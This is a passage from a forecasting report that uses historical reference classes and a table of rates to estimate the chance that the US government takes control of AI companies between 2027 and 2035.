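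It would be fairer to treat AI as one technology and count only the years since it became strategic. If that was around 2023, AI adds about four years without a takeover to the 546 counted earlier, and the yearly risk stays at 0.73%. For state-led development, the past AI class deserves some weight because of the talent and equipment companies have accumulated, but giving it more weight than the other four classes combined is hard to justify.

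### Is AI too unusual for any class?

Some people would reject all of these classes because they think no earlier technology was like AI. They usually point to the scale of private spending, the number of rival companies and the ease of copying a model.

The spending is unusual. The $285.9 billion in American private investment that Woodward and Rogoyski report for 2025 is nearly ten times the cost of all 43 federal equity deals in Mint's count. The government is unlikely to buy the whole industry at those prices, but takeovers don't always involve a purchase. The Post Office didn't buy AT&T's network in 1918, and Sanders's bill would collect shares as a tax. The railroads were also one of the country's largest industries when the government took them over. High spending is a better argument against a long takeover, since the government would have to keep paying for new data centers.

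Competition between companies seems to affect the form of government control more than its likelihood. The government took over radio and the railroads even though there were many radio stations and hundreds of railroad companies. Four workshop participants thought the government wouldn't want to favor one AI company over the others, and they saw this as a reason to expect a consortium. If they are right, competition makes the government less likely to nationalize a single company but has little effect on the likelihood of government leadership.

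The argument from copying is probably the strongest. An oil field or a railroad can have only one operator at a time, but a government can run a copy of a model while the company keeps the original. An intelligence agency that wants a model for its own work therefore has less need to own the developer. The government eventually lost control of encryption, which is also easy to copy. But rivals can copy a stolen model too, so a government that feared theft might want to control the developer's security and guard its computers itself.

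A common reply is that every candidate case was unusual. Nobody had seen anything like the atomic bomb in 1945, and radio crossed borders in a way that no earlier business had. This is a good reply to someone who thinks being unusual is enough to make history irrelevant, because the average rate already comes from unusual cases. If their unusual features raised the risk of a government takeover about as often as they lowered it, one more unusual case should make the forecast less certain without raising or lowering it.

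But the reply doesn't work against a specific argument that a feature lowers the risk. A researcher could test such arguments by using only sources from before the outcome to list what contemporaries found unusual about each technology. The researcher could then check whether the features that supposedly protect AI were rarer among the technologies that governments took over. The railroads already make it doubtful that size or the number of companies offers protection. If the ease of copying and the risk of losing staff together halve the odds, a forecast of 6% falls to 3%, which would cancel out a likelihood ratio of 2 from the political news.

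### The spread across defensible choices

The rate depends on decisions that reasonable people could make differently. The next table shows how much, by applying six definitions of the event and three reading dates to the demonstration set of twelve technologies. The "settled year" is the year in the original coding. Nine of the twelve were at risk of a takeover. Nuclear technology is coded for weapons throughout.

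| What counts | Settled year | Most state-controlled point | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12: the state owns it or decides alone | 4/12 (33%) | 7/12 (58%) | 2/12 (17%) |
| All 12: the state at least shares decisions | 6/12 (50%) | 9/12 (75%) | 3/12 (25%) |
| 9 at risk: the state owns it or decides alone | 1/9 (11%) | 4/9 (44%) | 0/9 (0%) |
| 9 at risk: the state at least shares decisions | 3/9 (33%) | 6/9 (67%) | 1/9 (11%) |
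| 9 at risk: takeover of the whole industry | 0/9 (0%) | 2/9 (22%) | 0/9 (0%) |
| 9 at risk: takeover of any company | 0/9 (0%) | 3/9 (33%) | 0/9 (0%) |

The eighteen rates run from 0% to 75%. The high figures in the middle column come partly from short episodes, such as the government's control of radio and telephones in the First World War. Some of the codes are also debatable. The computer counts as state-controlled in 1945 because the Army paid for ENIAC, although no company lost anything as a result. Counting the government's near-monopoly on encryption before the 1970s would add another case to the first four entries in the middle column.

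Choosing a question removes much of the spread. Only the last two rows concern takeovers, and they range from 0% to 33%. The 33% covers each technology's whole history, so the rate for a shorter period is lower. The nine technologies have had private American developers or operators for a combined total of roughly 780 years, or about 87 nine-year periods. The government took over a whole industry in about two of those periods (2%), and at least one company in about four (5%).

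The seven general-purpose technologies gave 1% and 6% for the same two events. The two sets share the airplane and the computer, and both depend on the same world wars, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Together they give a range of about 1% to 6% for a takeover between 2027 and 2035, before any adjustment for AI. If the evidence about AI could reasonably halve or double the odds, the range becomes 0.5% to 11%. The statistical uncertainty from having so few takeovers would widen it further.
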